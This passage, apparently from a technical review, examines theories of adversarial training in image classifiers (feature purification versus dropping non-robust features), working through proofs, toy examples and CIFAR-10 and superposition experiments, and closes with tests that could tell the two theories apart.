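In Theorem 5.3, Allen-Zhu and Li start from a network that has finished clean training, which takes about $d^{1.01}/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. They then run about $k^{2+c}/\eta$ steps of adversarial training, where $c$ is a small constant. Ignoring constants and the small exponent $c$, purification in the example takes about a fiftieth as many steps as learning the features. The perturbations have an $\ell_2$ length of at most $\tau=1/k^{0.5+c}$, just under the size of one active entry.

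For any attack algorithm that meets a mild smoothness condition, the resulting network classifies almost all inputs correctly under that algorithm's own attack. The guarantee is stronger if the algorithm is the fast gradient method:

$$\Pr\big[\exists\,\delta,\ \|\delta\|_2\le\tau:\ \mathrm{sign}(f(x+\delta))\ne y\big]\le o(1).$$

This covers every perturbation within the radius, including those that no attack produced during training. Whichever algorithm supplies the perturbations, the weights change very little:

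$$\sum_i\|w_i'-w_i\|_2^2\;=\;o(1)\cdot\sum_i\|w_i\|_2^2 ,$$

where $w_i$ and $w_i'$ are neuron $i$'s weights before and after adversarial training. In the example, deleting a neuron's whole mixture removes about 2% of its squared length.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude from this that adversarial training mostly cleans a small part of each feature that clean training has already found. Under this principle, which they call feature purification, adversarial training neither learns new robust features nor discards existing non-robust ones.

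### A purified copy close by

Allen-Zhu and Li compare the network with a purified copy rather than tracking the mixture itself during adversarial training. They write each neuron's weights as $w_i=g_i+v_i$, where $g_i$ contains the few large components and $v_i$ is everything else, which at the start is mainly the mixture. The copy keeps only the $g_i$.

They first show that the copy is robust. Its output on an attacked input differs from the clean-trained network's output on the clean input by an amount of order $\tau\sqrt k$, which is small when $\tau$ is below $1/\sqrt k$.

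Next, they fix which neurons are on and which are off, using the pattern at the clean input. With that pattern fixed, the output is linear in the $v_i$, and the loss is convex. The true network behaves almost like this simplified one, because perturbations within the radius switch few neurons that matter. For a convex loss, a standard bound on gradient descent then gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(L_{\mathrm{adv}}(w^{(t)})-L_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)\;\le\;\frac{C\,\|w^{(0)}-g\|^2}{\eta T}+O\!\Big(\frac1{\log d}\Big),$$

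where $C$ is a constant, $w^{(0)}$ is the clean-trained network, $L_{\mathrm{clean}}$ its loss on clean data, and $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ the loss on attacked data. The squared distance to the copy is only about $k^2/d$ per neuron, since clean training has already done most of the work. A short run therefore brings the adversarial loss down to nearly the level of the clean loss. The same inequality keeps the weights from drifting far from the copy, which is why the total change stays small.

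With the on/off pattern fixed, the output is also linear in the perturbation. A single gradient step of full length is then nearly the strongest possible attack, so training on such steps protects against all others. In image networks, single-step training can cause a sudden loss of robustness. This cannot happen in the setting of Theorem 5.3, because the radius is small and a little noise smooths each ReLU.

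The proof does not show that the mixture disappears from each neuron. It bounds the distance between the network and its purified copy by roughly the starting distance, so the $v_i$ could keep their starting length. Allen-Zhu and Li claim only that good attacks during training stop the active neurons' mixtures from adding up to something an attacker can exploit. The mixtures could still be present and cancel each other out. The appendix also bounds the average loss over the run, not the loss at the last step, although Allen-Zhu and Li say that a longer proof would cover any stopping time of the same order.

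### The radii at which the two methods differ

Clean training fails, with an accuracy of at most 0.01%, against perturbations of length about $\sqrt d/k^2$. Adversarial training reaches 99.9% against perturbations up to about $1/\sqrt k$. Both figures hold for large enough $d$ and without input noise, and both lengths leave out tiny powers of $d$. Adversarial training provably wins when the first length is below the second, which requires $k$ to be greater than $d^{1/3}$. The proof also needs $k$ to be less than about $d^{0.4}$, because error terms of order $k^{2.5}/d$ would otherwise be too large. With a million directions and all constants set to 1, the range looks like this:

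| Active directions, $k$ | Length that defeats clean training, $\sqrt d/k^2$ | Length that adversarial training withstands, $1/\sqrt k$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.0 |
| 145 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 1.7 |
| 250 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 4.0 |

The ratio is $k^{1.5}/\sqrt d$, which is at most $d^{0.1}$ in the proven range. A hundredfold difference would need $10^{20}$ dimensions, and for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, the ratio would be at most 2.2. So the theorem shows that purification helps, but it gives little reason to expect a dramatic improvement at realistic sizes. Clean training keeps producing harmful mixtures up to $k\approx\sqrt d$, where the ratio could reach about 32 for a million directions, but Allen-Zhu and Li do not prove that adversarial training removes them there.

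### The example after purification

If adversarial training completely deleted the mixtures from the network with 145 active directions, the old attack, a perturbation of length 0.083 along $Mw^*$, would shift the output by about 0.012 instead of about 1.7. The remaining shift comes from the main components.

An attacker has to find something else to use, and turning on silent neurons takes a large share of the perturbation. If the threshold is about 0.041, half the size of an active entry, then half the available length is used just to bring a single silent neuron to the point where it starts to output anything. Even if the attacker puts the entire perturbation into that neuron, it adds only about 0.04 to the output.

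The best remaining attack weakens the features that are really in the input. It spreads the perturbation evenly over the 145 active directions, against the label, so that each entry changes by $0.083/\sqrt{145}\approx0.0069$. The output then shifts by

$$145\times0.0069=\tau\sqrt k\approx1.0 .$$

This attack depends on the input. Photographs with different active features need different perturbations, and a perturbation made for one has little effect on another. The attack also changes the votes that define the label, so no classifier could be robust to a much larger perturbation of this kind. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore call the radius of about $1/\sqrt k$ information-theoretically optimal.

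The improvement in the example is modest. Before purification, the best first-order attack of length 0.083 used both the mixtures and the active features, and shifted the output by about 2.0. Purification halves that shift to about 1.0. If the sum of the votes is roughly normal, a shift of 1.0 would still change about two thirds of the answers, and the 0.57 shift from an attack of length 0.048 would change about 43%. Robust accuracy becomes near-perfect in the limit as $d$ grows, at radii that shrink slightly faster than $1/\sqrt k$.

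*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) draws the same distinction in a related theoretical model. An attacker can always target the features that are active in an input, but can target the inactive ones only when hidden neurons mix several features. The network is most robust only when every hidden neuron has at most one feature.

### Perturbations that may change every pixel

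Theorem 5.4 extends the result to $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius $\tau$. It requires each dictionary direction to involve few coordinates and each coordinate to belong to few directions. In the simplest such dictionary, each direction is a single coordinate. An attacker can then shift each neuron's mixture by $d\cdot\tau\cdot k/d=\tau k$, and the output by $\tau k^2$, so a radius of about $1/k^2$ defeats the clean-trained network. The adversarially trained network provably withstands any perturbation of radius about $1/k^{1.75}$.

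With 145 active directions, those radii are 0.000048 and 0.00017, a ratio of about 3.5. Pure features should permit a radius near $1/k$, or 0.007, because an $\ell_\infty$ attacker could shift their combined output by only $\tau k$. The proven radius is smaller because the proof still allows for leftover mixtures about as large as those that clean training produced. As in the $\ell_2$ case, the appendix proves an advantage over clean training only when $k$ is between about $d^{1/3}$ and $d^{0.4}$.

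### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

The theorems cover artificial data, so Allen-Zhu and Li also trained three image classifiers on CIFAR-10: AlexNet, ResNet-16 and ResNet-34. All three are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and a filter's weights play the part of a feature. The $\ell_\infty$ attacks used seven steps of PGD. The $\ell_2$ attacks used a variant of PGD that adds Gaussian noise to the image. For ResNet-34, the robust accuracies were as follows, with clean accuracy in brackets:

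| Attack | Clean training | Adversarial training from random weights | Adversarial training from clean-trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 4/255 | 0.0% (93.9%) | 61.4% (82.3%) | 61.9% (83.9%) |
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 8/255 | 0.0% (93.9%) | 45.7% (71.6%) | 46.0% (73.7%) |
| $\ell_2$, radius 0.5, noise 0.12 | 0.0% (93.9%) | 59.8% (78.3%) | 60.0% (79.2%) |
| $\ell_2$, radius 1, noise 0.25 | 0.0% (93.9%) | 42.3% (64.3%) | 42.2% (65.5%) |

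The two right-hand columns show almost identical accuracy. This matters because Theorem 5.3 assumes that adversarial training starts from a clean-trained network instead of the usual random weights. Allen-Zhu and Li expect adversarial training from random weights to avoid mixtures from the beginning instead of learning and then removing them, but they have no theorem for that case. The similar accuracy suggests that their assumption is harmless, but it doesn't establish that the two procedures learn the same features.

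The table also contains a result that the theory does not predict. In the sparse coding model, a purified network is almost perfect on both clean and attacked inputs. ResNet-34 lost between 10 and 30 percentage points of clean accuracy and still misclassified 38% to 58% of attacked images. Deleting a component that has almost no effect on clean inputs should not reduce clean accuracy that much. Either adversarial training also changes something useful, or real images lack the clear separation between features and mixtures that the model assumes.

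### Retraining one layer at a time

The theory describes a single hidden layer, so Allen-Zhu and Li designed an experiment to isolate individual layers of ResNet-34, which has 31 convolutional layers. They first trained the whole network adversarially for 50 epochs (passes through the data). Then they chose a layer, froze every layer below it, and randomized the weights of the chosen layer and every layer above it. They trained the randomized layers on clean images for 50 epochs, then on attacked images until clean and robust accuracy matched those of the original network, which usually took fewer than 50 epochs.

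After the clean phase, robust accuracy was still 0%, even though all the frozen layers came from a robust network. Robust features in the lower layers evidently do not protect a network whose upper layers were trained only on clean data. This fits the idea that clean gradients create new mixtures in any layer they update. In the sparse coding model, mixtures would accumulate even if every neuron started as a pure feature $M_j$, because the update that produces them doesn't depend on random initialization. But the experiment cannot identify the cause, because any theory in which clean training favours fragile functions would predict the same result.

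Allen-Zhu and Li also compared each neuron's weights at different stages of the experiment. As a rough standard for purification, they suggest that most neurons' weights should have an absolute cosine similarity below about 0.2 with their random starting values, but above about 0.8 between the clean and adversarial phases. Different neurons should also have cosines below about 0.2 with each other. They report that AlexNet and ResNet-34 fit this pattern. In ResNet-34, the weights from the clean phase gave a clean accuracy above 80% and a robust accuracy of 0%, while the weights from the adversarial phase gave a clean accuracy above 65% and a robust accuracy above 42%.

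The high cosine between phases is the best evidence that adversarial training can make a network robust without replacing its features, but it depends partly on the stopping rule. Allen-Zhu and Li warn that if the last phase continued indefinitely, weight decay might change individual neurons too much, and two of them could swap places. A cosine of 0.8 also leaves room for other changes, since 36% of the squared length of the new weight vector is at right angles to the old one, compared with about 2% for the purified neurons in the example. The cosine can't show whether the changed part was a dense mixture.

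### Are the features purer?

Visualising the features gives some idea of what changed. Allen-Zhu and Li visualised neurons in deep layers by starting from a random image and repeatedly adjusting it to increase a neuron's activation, for 2,000 gradient steps. This method yields mostly noise with clean-trained networks, but it yielded recognisable shapes with adversarially trained ones, and the effect was more pronounced after training against stronger attacks. For one ResNet neuron, the image changed from a car mixed with noise to a plain car. Dense mixtures would explain the noise, but the comparisons are qualitative and cover only selected neurons.

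Sparse reconstruction measures how pure the features are. If features are close to the true dictionary directions, a few of them should be enough to rebuild an image. Allen-Zhu and Li used the Lasso to rebuild 100 images separately from random, clean-trained and adversarially trained features. The clean-trained features already allowed sparse reconstructions, but reconstructions of the same quality needed even fewer adversarially trained features. For AlexNet, the reconstructions used on average at most 4.05% of the adversarially trained features.

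They then reconstructed the adversarial perturbations for both kinds of network from the adversarially trained features. Perturbations that fooled clean-trained networks needed many features at once, while those that fooled adversarially trained networks needed fewer and looked more like real images. In the numerical example, purification likewise forced the attacker to give up a dense direction and use the features in the input. The robust features could still represent the dense perturbations, since a regression on those features reproduced them almost exactly, with an error below 0.00005 for AlexNet and below $10^{-9}$ for the ResNets.

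This is the CIFAR-10 experiment most specific to dense mixtures, because it measures density, which accuracy and cosines do not. The result is still a correlation, because adversarial training changes many things about a network, and Allen-Zhu and Li did not remove just the dense part of clean-trained weights to see whether the network became robust. The networks are also small by 2026 standards, and the images are only 32 by 32 pixels.

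### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments study the question through superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and interfere. An attacker can exploit this overlap much as in the sparse coding model, by slightly activating many interfering features so that their effects add up. Superposition arises because the layer lacks room for its features, whereas in the sparse coding model the directions are perpendicular and there is room for all of them, so gradient descent alone creates the mixtures.

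Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Networks this simple allow superposition to be calculated directly from the weights. For adversarial training, they mixed clean and attacked inputs equally, with perturbations a tenth as long as the input. At the same data sparsity, the adversarially trained networks had less superposition than the ordinary ones. In one pair of networks they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high without adversarial training. An attack on the ordinary network activated many interfering features at once, while the robust network's features responded similarly to attacked and clean inputs.

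The robust networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the total. This would fit the purification theory, in which overlaps are dangerous mainly because they all point in the same direction, but the experiment did not test whether they do.

Their evidence from a larger network is less direct. They took versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet photographs with $\ell_2$ radii of 0, 1, 3 or 5. They then trained sparse autoencoders on each version's activations. These auxiliary networks rebuild a layer's activity from a few learned directions at a time. At the same sparsity, reconstruction was better for more robust classifiers. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's Lasso results, which came from much smaller images. But as Gorton and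 Lewis point out, an autoencoder also does better when there are fewer features to model, so a network that had discarded some features without cleaning the rest could produce the same result.

The number of features does not consistently rise or fall either. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) covers networks from a single layer up to ResNet-18 on digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, with four strengths of adversarial training. Stronger adversarial training reduced or increased the measured number of features depending on task difficulty and network capacity, and higher capacity shifted the effect towards an increase. Under the strict form of the purification principle, where adversarial training neither adds nor removes features, the number should stay about the same. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reproduces the drop in superposition that Gorton and Lewis found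 in small networks, and traces it at least partly to features that the adversarially trained networks no longer represent.

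## Does adversarial training clean features or drop some of them?

Adversarial training may clean some features and drop others, depending on whether each feature is strong enough to survive the attack. Under feature purification, training keeps every useful feature and removes only the dense mixtures. Under a rival theory, the network drops non-robust features, which predict the label on clean data but can be erased by a perturbation within the radius, because it cannot rely on them to withstand attacks. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove a version of this theory for a two-layer network. Yuanzhi Li helped develop both theories. Experiments on very small networks also suggest that networks drop features, though in some of them the design of the data nearly guarantees this result.

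### Strong, rare features and weak, common ones

In Li and Li's data model, an image is a list of patches, and each patch is a vector. Each class $j$ has a robust feature $u_j$ and a non-robust feature $v_j$. All these features are perpendicular unit vectors, and each lies along a single coordinate. A patch in an image of class $y$ contains one of the class's two features, plus Gaussian noise $\xi_p$:

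$$x_p=\alpha\,u_y+\xi_p\;\;\text{(robust patch)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad x_p=\beta\,v_y+\xi_p\;\;\text{(non-robust patch)}.$$

The robust feature is much stronger, so $\alpha$ is well above $\beta$. But non-robust patches are so common that

$$\sum_{\text{robust patches}}\alpha^3\;\ll\;\sum_{\text{non-robust patches}}\beta^3 .$$

The $\ell_\infty$ attacks have a radius $\varepsilon$ far below $\alpha$ but at least about as large as $\beta$, so an attacker can erase $v_y$ from a patch but can only weaken $u_y$. Li and Li compare the robust feature to a cat's ears, which appear in a few patches, and the non-robust feature to fur texture that blends into the background in most of the others.

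The condition on the cubes requires more than eight non-robust patches for each robust one if the robust feature is twice as strong as the non-robust one, and more than a thousand if it is ten times as strong. In the appendix, the number of patches and both strengths stay constant as the dimension grows, so "much larger" can only mean larger by some constant factor.

For each class $i$, the network adds up the responses of $m$ neurons to every patch:

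$$F_i(X)=\sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{p}\phi(\langle w_{i,r},x_p\rangle).$$

The network predicts the class with the largest total. The activation $\phi$ is a smoothed ReLU. In Li and Li's simulation, it is zero for negative $z$, $z^3/3$ for $z$ between 0 and 1, and $z-2/3$ above that. A network whose weights are large multiples of the $u_i$ features classifies almost all clean images correctly, and so does one that uses only the $v_i$ features. Which features the network learns therefore depends on which grow faster, not on the clean loss alone.

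### A race between two growth rates

During training, the weights of each neuron for class $i$ stay close to $A\,u_i+B\,v_i$, where $A$ and $B$ start out tiny and random. A robust patch gives the inner product $\alpha A$, so it contributes $\phi(\alpha A)$ to the output. The derivative of this contribution with respect to $A$ is $\alpha\,\phi'(\alpha A)$. While the inner product is small, $\phi$ is cubic, and the derivative equals $\alpha^3A^2$. The same calculation works for $B$, and adding up the patches gives the growth equations for clean training:

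$$A_{t+1}=A_t+c\,\eta\,A_t^2\sum_{\text{robust}}\alpha^3,\qquad B_{t+1}=B_t+c\,\eta\,B_t^2\sum_{\text{non-robust}}\beta^3 .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $c$ is a factor from the loss that hardly changes early in training. The cubes in the data assumption come from this calculation, so the assumption is equivalent to the non-robust feature having the faster growth rate.

The simulation uses two classes and 16 patches per image. One patch is robust and has strength 2, and the other fifteen are non-robust and have strength 1. The sums are $2^3=8$ and $15\times1^3=15$. A ratio of less than two seems too small to decide much, but each component grows with its own square, so a small lead quickly widens. If we treat the steps as continuous, the equations have the solutions

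$$\frac1{A_t}=\frac1{A_0}-8c\eta t,\qquad \frac1{B_t}=\frac1{B_0}-15c\eta t .$$

If both components start at the same value, $1/A$ has lost only $8/15$ of that value's reciprocal by the time $1/B$ reaches zero, meaning that $B$ has grown explosively. $A$ is then just 2.1 times as large as at the start. In the real network, $B$ stops growing explosively when $\phi$ becomes linear. By then the network classifies the training images with a wide margin, so the gradients fade before the robust feature can catch up.

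Theorem 4.3 proves this outcome when the dimension is large enough. After clean training, the network correctly classifies all training images and almost all new ones. It also classifies almost all images correctly when only their non-robust features are present. An attack that replaces $v_y$ with another class's non-robust feature fools it almost every time. The formula for this attack doesn't depend on the trained network, so the patch model, like the mixture theory, predicts that attacks transfer between networks.

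### How an attack stops the non-robust feature

For adversarial training, Li and Li use an attack that takes one gradient step against the output of the correct class and clips the result to the radius $\varepsilon$. If the step size is $\tilde\eta$, the attack weakens a robust patch from $\alpha$ to

$$\alpha'=\alpha-\min\Big\{\varepsilon,\;\tilde\eta\,\alpha^2\sum_{s}A_s^3\Big\},$$

where the sum runs over the neurons of the correct class. The strength $\beta'$ of an attacked non-robust patch has the same formula, with $\beta$ and $B_s$ in place of $\alpha$ and $A_s$. Putting these strengths into the earlier equations gives approximate growth equations for adversarial training:

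$$A_{t+1}\approx A_t+c\,\eta\,A_t^2\sum_{\text{robust}}(\alpha')^3,\qquad B_{t+1}\approx B_t+c\,\eta\,B_t^2\sum_{\text{non-robust}}(\beta')^3 .$$

At the start, all the components are tiny, so the attack barely changes the patches and the network learns the non-robust feature faster, as in clean training. But the attack on that feature strengthens as $B$ grows. In the simulation, $\beta$ is 1, $\tilde\eta$ is 1,000 and the radius is 1.2. Once the cubes $B_s^3$ add up to 0.001, which one neuron with $B=0.1$ is enough to reach, the attack cancels the non-robust feature completely. $\beta'$ is then zero, and $B$ stops growing.

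A full-strength attack also reduces the robust feature from 2 to 0.8, and its growth term from 8 to $0.8^3\approx0.51$. The robust feature now grows at about a sixteenth of its former rate, but the weak feature stops growing entirely, and the loss on attacked images stays high enough for training to continue. So in this model, attacks slow the learning of robust features rather than speed it up.

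These equations never make $B$ shrink. If the attack makes $\beta'$ negative, $\phi$ outputs zero and passes on no gradient. "Dropping" a feature here means that it stops growing early, whereas in the sparse coding model, attacked inputs shrink the dense mixture.

In the simulation's first phase, roughly the first 150 epochs of adversarial training, the network mainly learned non-robust features and reached perfect clean accuracy, while its robust accuracy stayed at zero. In the second phase, the non-robust features levelled off, and the robust features and robust accuracy began to rise. In clean training, the non-robust features dominated throughout.

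Theorem 4.4 states that adversarial training from random weights produces a network that has learned the robust features and correctly classifies almost all new images under every perturbation within the radius. The claim about every perturbation looks too strong. The attack used in training only lowers the output of the correct class, but an attacker could also add the wrong class's robust feature to every patch. With the simulation's numbers, the correct class would then have one patch of strength 0.8 and the wrong class sixteen patches of strength 1.2. A network that relied only on robust features, with equal weight for each class, would choose the wrong class. The same attack works for any strengths that satisfy the condition on the cubes, because there are always enough patches for many small additions to outweigh the few strong ones. In the simulation, PGD may have missed this attack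 because $\phi$ is almost flat near zero. The problem affects the robustness guarantee, but not the growth equations or their prediction about which feature dominates.

### Tests on images

Real images don't come with labelled robust and non-robust features, so Li and Li built stand-ins. For each image in a dataset, they searched for another image that produced nearly the same internal representation in a reference network. They called the result non-robust if the reference network was clean-trained and robust if it was adversarially trained. They trained further networks and measured their accuracy on both sets, using ResNet-18 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, for CIFAR-10 and for photographs of house numbers (SVHN).

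| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on non-robust images | Accuracy on robust images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | clean | 99.6% | 0.0% | 88.1% | 44.6% |
| MNIST | adversarial | 99.4% | 94.4% | 39.5% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | clean | 95.7% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 86.3% | 45.1% | 10.9% | 67.9% |
| SVHN | clean | 96.8% | 0.2% | 73.9% | 65.4% |
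| SVHN | adversarial | 92.0% | 58.6% | 35.5% | 77.0% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced accuracy on the non-robust images from 92% to 11%, about chance for ten classes. Accuracy on the robust images rose only from 61% to 68%, so clean training had already taught the network much of what it needed to recognise them. This doesn't fit the patch model well, in which the robust component barely grows during clean training. It fits better with the view that adversarial training mostly removes something.

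It is less clear what adversarial training removes. An image may reproduce a clean-trained network's activations through dense mixtures rather than weak but genuine features. A purified network would not respond to such an image, so the drop to 11% is compatible with both theories.

Li and Li also altered CIFAR-10 images of cats, dogs, cars and planes so that each image's representation in a reference network resembled that of an image from another class. They then tested the altered images on separately trained networks. Attacks made with a clean-trained reference fooled another clean-trained network in 54% to 80% of cases, depending on the pair of classes. Attacks made with an adversarially trained reference succeeded in only 1% to 11% of cases. Both theories again predict this, since under both, clean-trained networks share a weakness.

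The loss of clean accuracy is better evidence that adversarial training drops features. WideResNet-34-10 lost nine percentage points on CIFAR-10. Purification does not predict this loss, but dropping weak, predictive features could explain it. Theorem 4.4 itself does not predict the loss, because every image in the patch model has a robust feature that the network can still use. If some images had only non-robust patches, a network that dropped the non-robust features would misclassify them.

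### What small superposition experiments measure

Research on superposition offers a more direct look at features. In Gorton and Lewis's small networks, which compress 100 features into 20 hidden units, adversarial training lowered superposition. That sounds like cleaning, since features that overlap less interfere less. But their measure is based on the sum of the squared lengths of the features' weight vectors. A learned feature has a vector of length about 1 and an unlearned one a vector of length about 0, so the sum is roughly the number of features that the network represents. It doesn't depend on the angles between them. (They describe the measure as features per dimension, but as printed, the formula divides by the number of features, 100.)

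The average overlap between features was half as large in the robust network they examined, but this doesn't settle the question either. A missing feature overlaps with nothing, so dropping features lowers the average even if the others stay in place. Gorton and Lewis also report that robust networks had less superposition but "strikingly similar" geometric arrangements of features. If anything, this suggests that the robust networks had fewer features in the same basic arrangement.

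In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi tests the dropping theory on the same type of network. The data contain 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. A feature counts as dropped if its weight vector is shorter than 0.01. At four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest levels, the clean-trained network dropped none, so the network had room for the weak features there and adversarial training caused it to drop them.

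The design made this outcome very likely, though. The weak features are 30 times weaker than the strong ones, and the task is to reconstruct the input with the smallest squared error, so ignoring a weak feature adds only 1/900 as much error as ignoring a strong one. The attack radius is 10% of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4. Since a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, an attacker could easily erase or fake it. Reconstruction also has no class labels, so these features are non-robust only because they are weak, not because they predict a label unreliably.

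The data also don't reproduce the race between features in the patch model. When feature strengths are cubed, as in the growth equations, the 30 strong features total $30\times6^3=6{,}480$ and the 70 weak ones total only $70\times0.2^3=0.56$. Li and Li's condition requires the weak total to be larger. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training can drop weak features, but not why clean training would prefer them.

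Elimadi also ran the experiment with 100 features that all had the same distribution. The adversarially trained network still dropped more features than the clean-trained one at each of the four sparsity levels. These levels lie in a range chosen because the effect appears there. At much lower sparsity both networks drop most features, and at much higher sparsity both keep all of them. Since the features were statistically identical, the network can't have singled out non-robust ones. A more likely explanation is that attacks increase the loss caused by overlaps, so the network keeps fewer features and selects them largely by chance. A network may therefore drop features because it lacks room for them, even when none is inherently fragile.

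The same paper claims that the dropped features interfere more with other features, but the printed formula cannot measure this. It uses $WW^\top$, where $W$ has 20 rows for hidden units and 100 columns for features, so it compares hidden units. Overlaps between features are in $W^\top W$. The text refers to columns, so the code may have used the right matrix. Even then, Elimadi normalised the weights first, and if that scaled the nearly zero vector of a dropped feature to unit length, its direction would be weak evidence of real interference. The count of 70 dropped features doesn't depend on this formula.

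### Removing overlap without removing features

Cleaning would be a plausible explanation only if reducing overlap can protect a feature that the network keeps. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, provide evidence that it can. They trained small linear networks to add up the evidence for several classes and pick the class with the most. The networks had to squeeze this evidence through a few hidden units. If $W_e$ is the matrix that maps the input to the hidden units, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the vectors that read out classes $j$ and $k$, the best $\ell_2$ attack from $j$ to $k$ points along

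$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^\top(w_k-w_j).$$

In these networks, the columns of $W_e$ roughly match the class vectors, so the attack changes the evidence for a third class in proportion to that class's overlap with $w_k-w_j$. PGD produced nearly the same perturbations as the formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

With two hidden units, robust accuracy fell from 99% for two classes to 11% for eight. When there were as many hidden units as classes, the class vectors became perpendicular, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class vector to stay perpendicular to the others, which still overlapped. Attacks between the other classes then left the inputs for the perpendicular class unchanged. The network still represented that class, so removing overlap protected that class's inputs from these attacks without dropping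 the feature. But the researchers imposed this arrangement, and they leave the question of how adversarial training changes the geometry to future work.

In real image classifiers, overlap explains less. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class vectors predicted how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had 2 units but only 0.16 when it had 10. Going from 2 units to 10 cut the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12 but raised robust accuracy only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Attacks evidently exploited other weaknesses when the class vectors overlapped less. The researchers therefore describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

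They also found that overlap can grow without a narrow layer. When they raised weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variation in the representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between overlaps and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Thus a norm penalty can pack features more tightly, which is the opposite of cleaning them.

### Counting features in larger networks

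In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska and colleagues count the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a layer. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the layer's total activity, the effective number of features is

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

If 50 features have equal shares, $F$ is 50. If a few features account for most of the activity, $F$ is much smaller.

Adversarial training increased this feature count by up to 100% on two-class tasks and reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the count fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. The growth in the deep layers disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. The researchers conclude that networks add features for defence when they have spare capacity and cut features when they don't. Neither the purification account nor the feature-dropping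 account predicts a fourfold increase.

However, $F$ can change even if the network neither gains nor loses a feature. Four features with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give an $F$ of about 2.6, and the same four with equal shares give 4. Cleaning could shift the shares in this way. Bereska and colleagues treat $F$ as a basis for comparison, not a literal count. Some of their results also remain unexplained. With three classes, for example, moderate adversarial training raised $F$ and stronger training lowered it.

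Gorton and Lewis found that in the last stage of ResNet18, a clean image activated 126 autoencoder features on average, while an image attacked with PGD activated 351. This resembles the dense perturbations of the purification theory, which slightly disturb many features at once. But images from single-step attacks activated only 128 features in that stage, so not every attack has this effect.

### When the network can't represent the robust feature

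The theories so far assume that the network can represent a robust feature for every input. Lee and Chung study what happens when it can't. In their model, one patch of each image contains a robust feature and the remaining patches are noise. Most training images have a feature $u$ that the network can learn. A few have another feature $v$, and they force all the weights to stay perpendicular to $v$ so that the network can't detect it.

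Theorem 4.7 shows that if every training image contains $u$, adversarial training learns $u$, the network's response to noise stays as small as at the start, and the robust test error goes to zero. If a few images contain $v$ instead, the network still learns $u$. The gradients from the images with $u$ then fade, but the network has not yet fitted the images with $v$, so their gradients keep changing the weights. The network can fit these images only through their noise, so it memorises the noise of at least one of them. Its robust error is then at least about one half, even on new images that contain $u$. A constant number of images with $v$ can cause this, however large the training set is.

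In this model, training attacks change only the patch with the feature, while test attacks can change all patches. Training therefore does not discourage the network from memorising noise. Lee and Chung regard this as an idealised setting that makes the failure more revealing. But if training attacks also covered the noise patches, memorised noise would be vulnerable to attack during training too, and the outcome might differ. An earlier theory, *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023), reaches a similar result, in which the network partly learns the true feature, memorises the noise in its training images, and classifies new images well only if nobody attacks them.

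Experiments on CIFAR-10 give some support to the idea of unlearnable images. For each network architecture, Lee and Chung trained 60 models with six robust training methods and looked for training images that all 60 misclassified. They found 8,979 such images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. Larger networks could learn many of the images that smaller ones misclassified, so bad labels can't be the whole explanation. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of ResNet-18's learnable training images with unlearnable ones, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images grew.

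Reducing the pressure to fit these images seems to help. In adversarial distillation, a network learns from the probabilities that a robust teacher assigns to each class. The student's robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points between its peak and the end of training when the teacher was confident about the unlearnable images, but by only 0.5 points when the teacher was uncertain. Adversarial training can therefore add something harmful to a network's weights, which we wouldn't expect if it only cleaned or dropped features.

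### Measurements that would tell cleaning from dropping

Most of the experiments above measure totals or averages, which both processes can change in the same direction. A better test would follow individual features from the clean-trained network to the adversarially trained one. The two theories then make different predictions:

| Measurement | Cleaning | Dropping |
|---|---|---|
| Response to each feature on its own, at its normal strength | Nearly unchanged | Disappears for weak features |
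| Change in weights when adversarial training starts from a clean-trained network | Small, and along a shared direction in most neurons | Large in neurons that detected weak features |
| Clean accuracy | Nearly unchanged | Falls on images without strong features |
| Effect of deleting only the shared direction from clean-trained weights | Makes the network much more robust | Leaves it fragile |

The last test is the most informative because it changes the suspected cause directly. In a real network, the main difficulty would be finding the shared direction. The sparse coding model defines that direction in terms of a dictionary, and nobody knows the dictionary for photographs.

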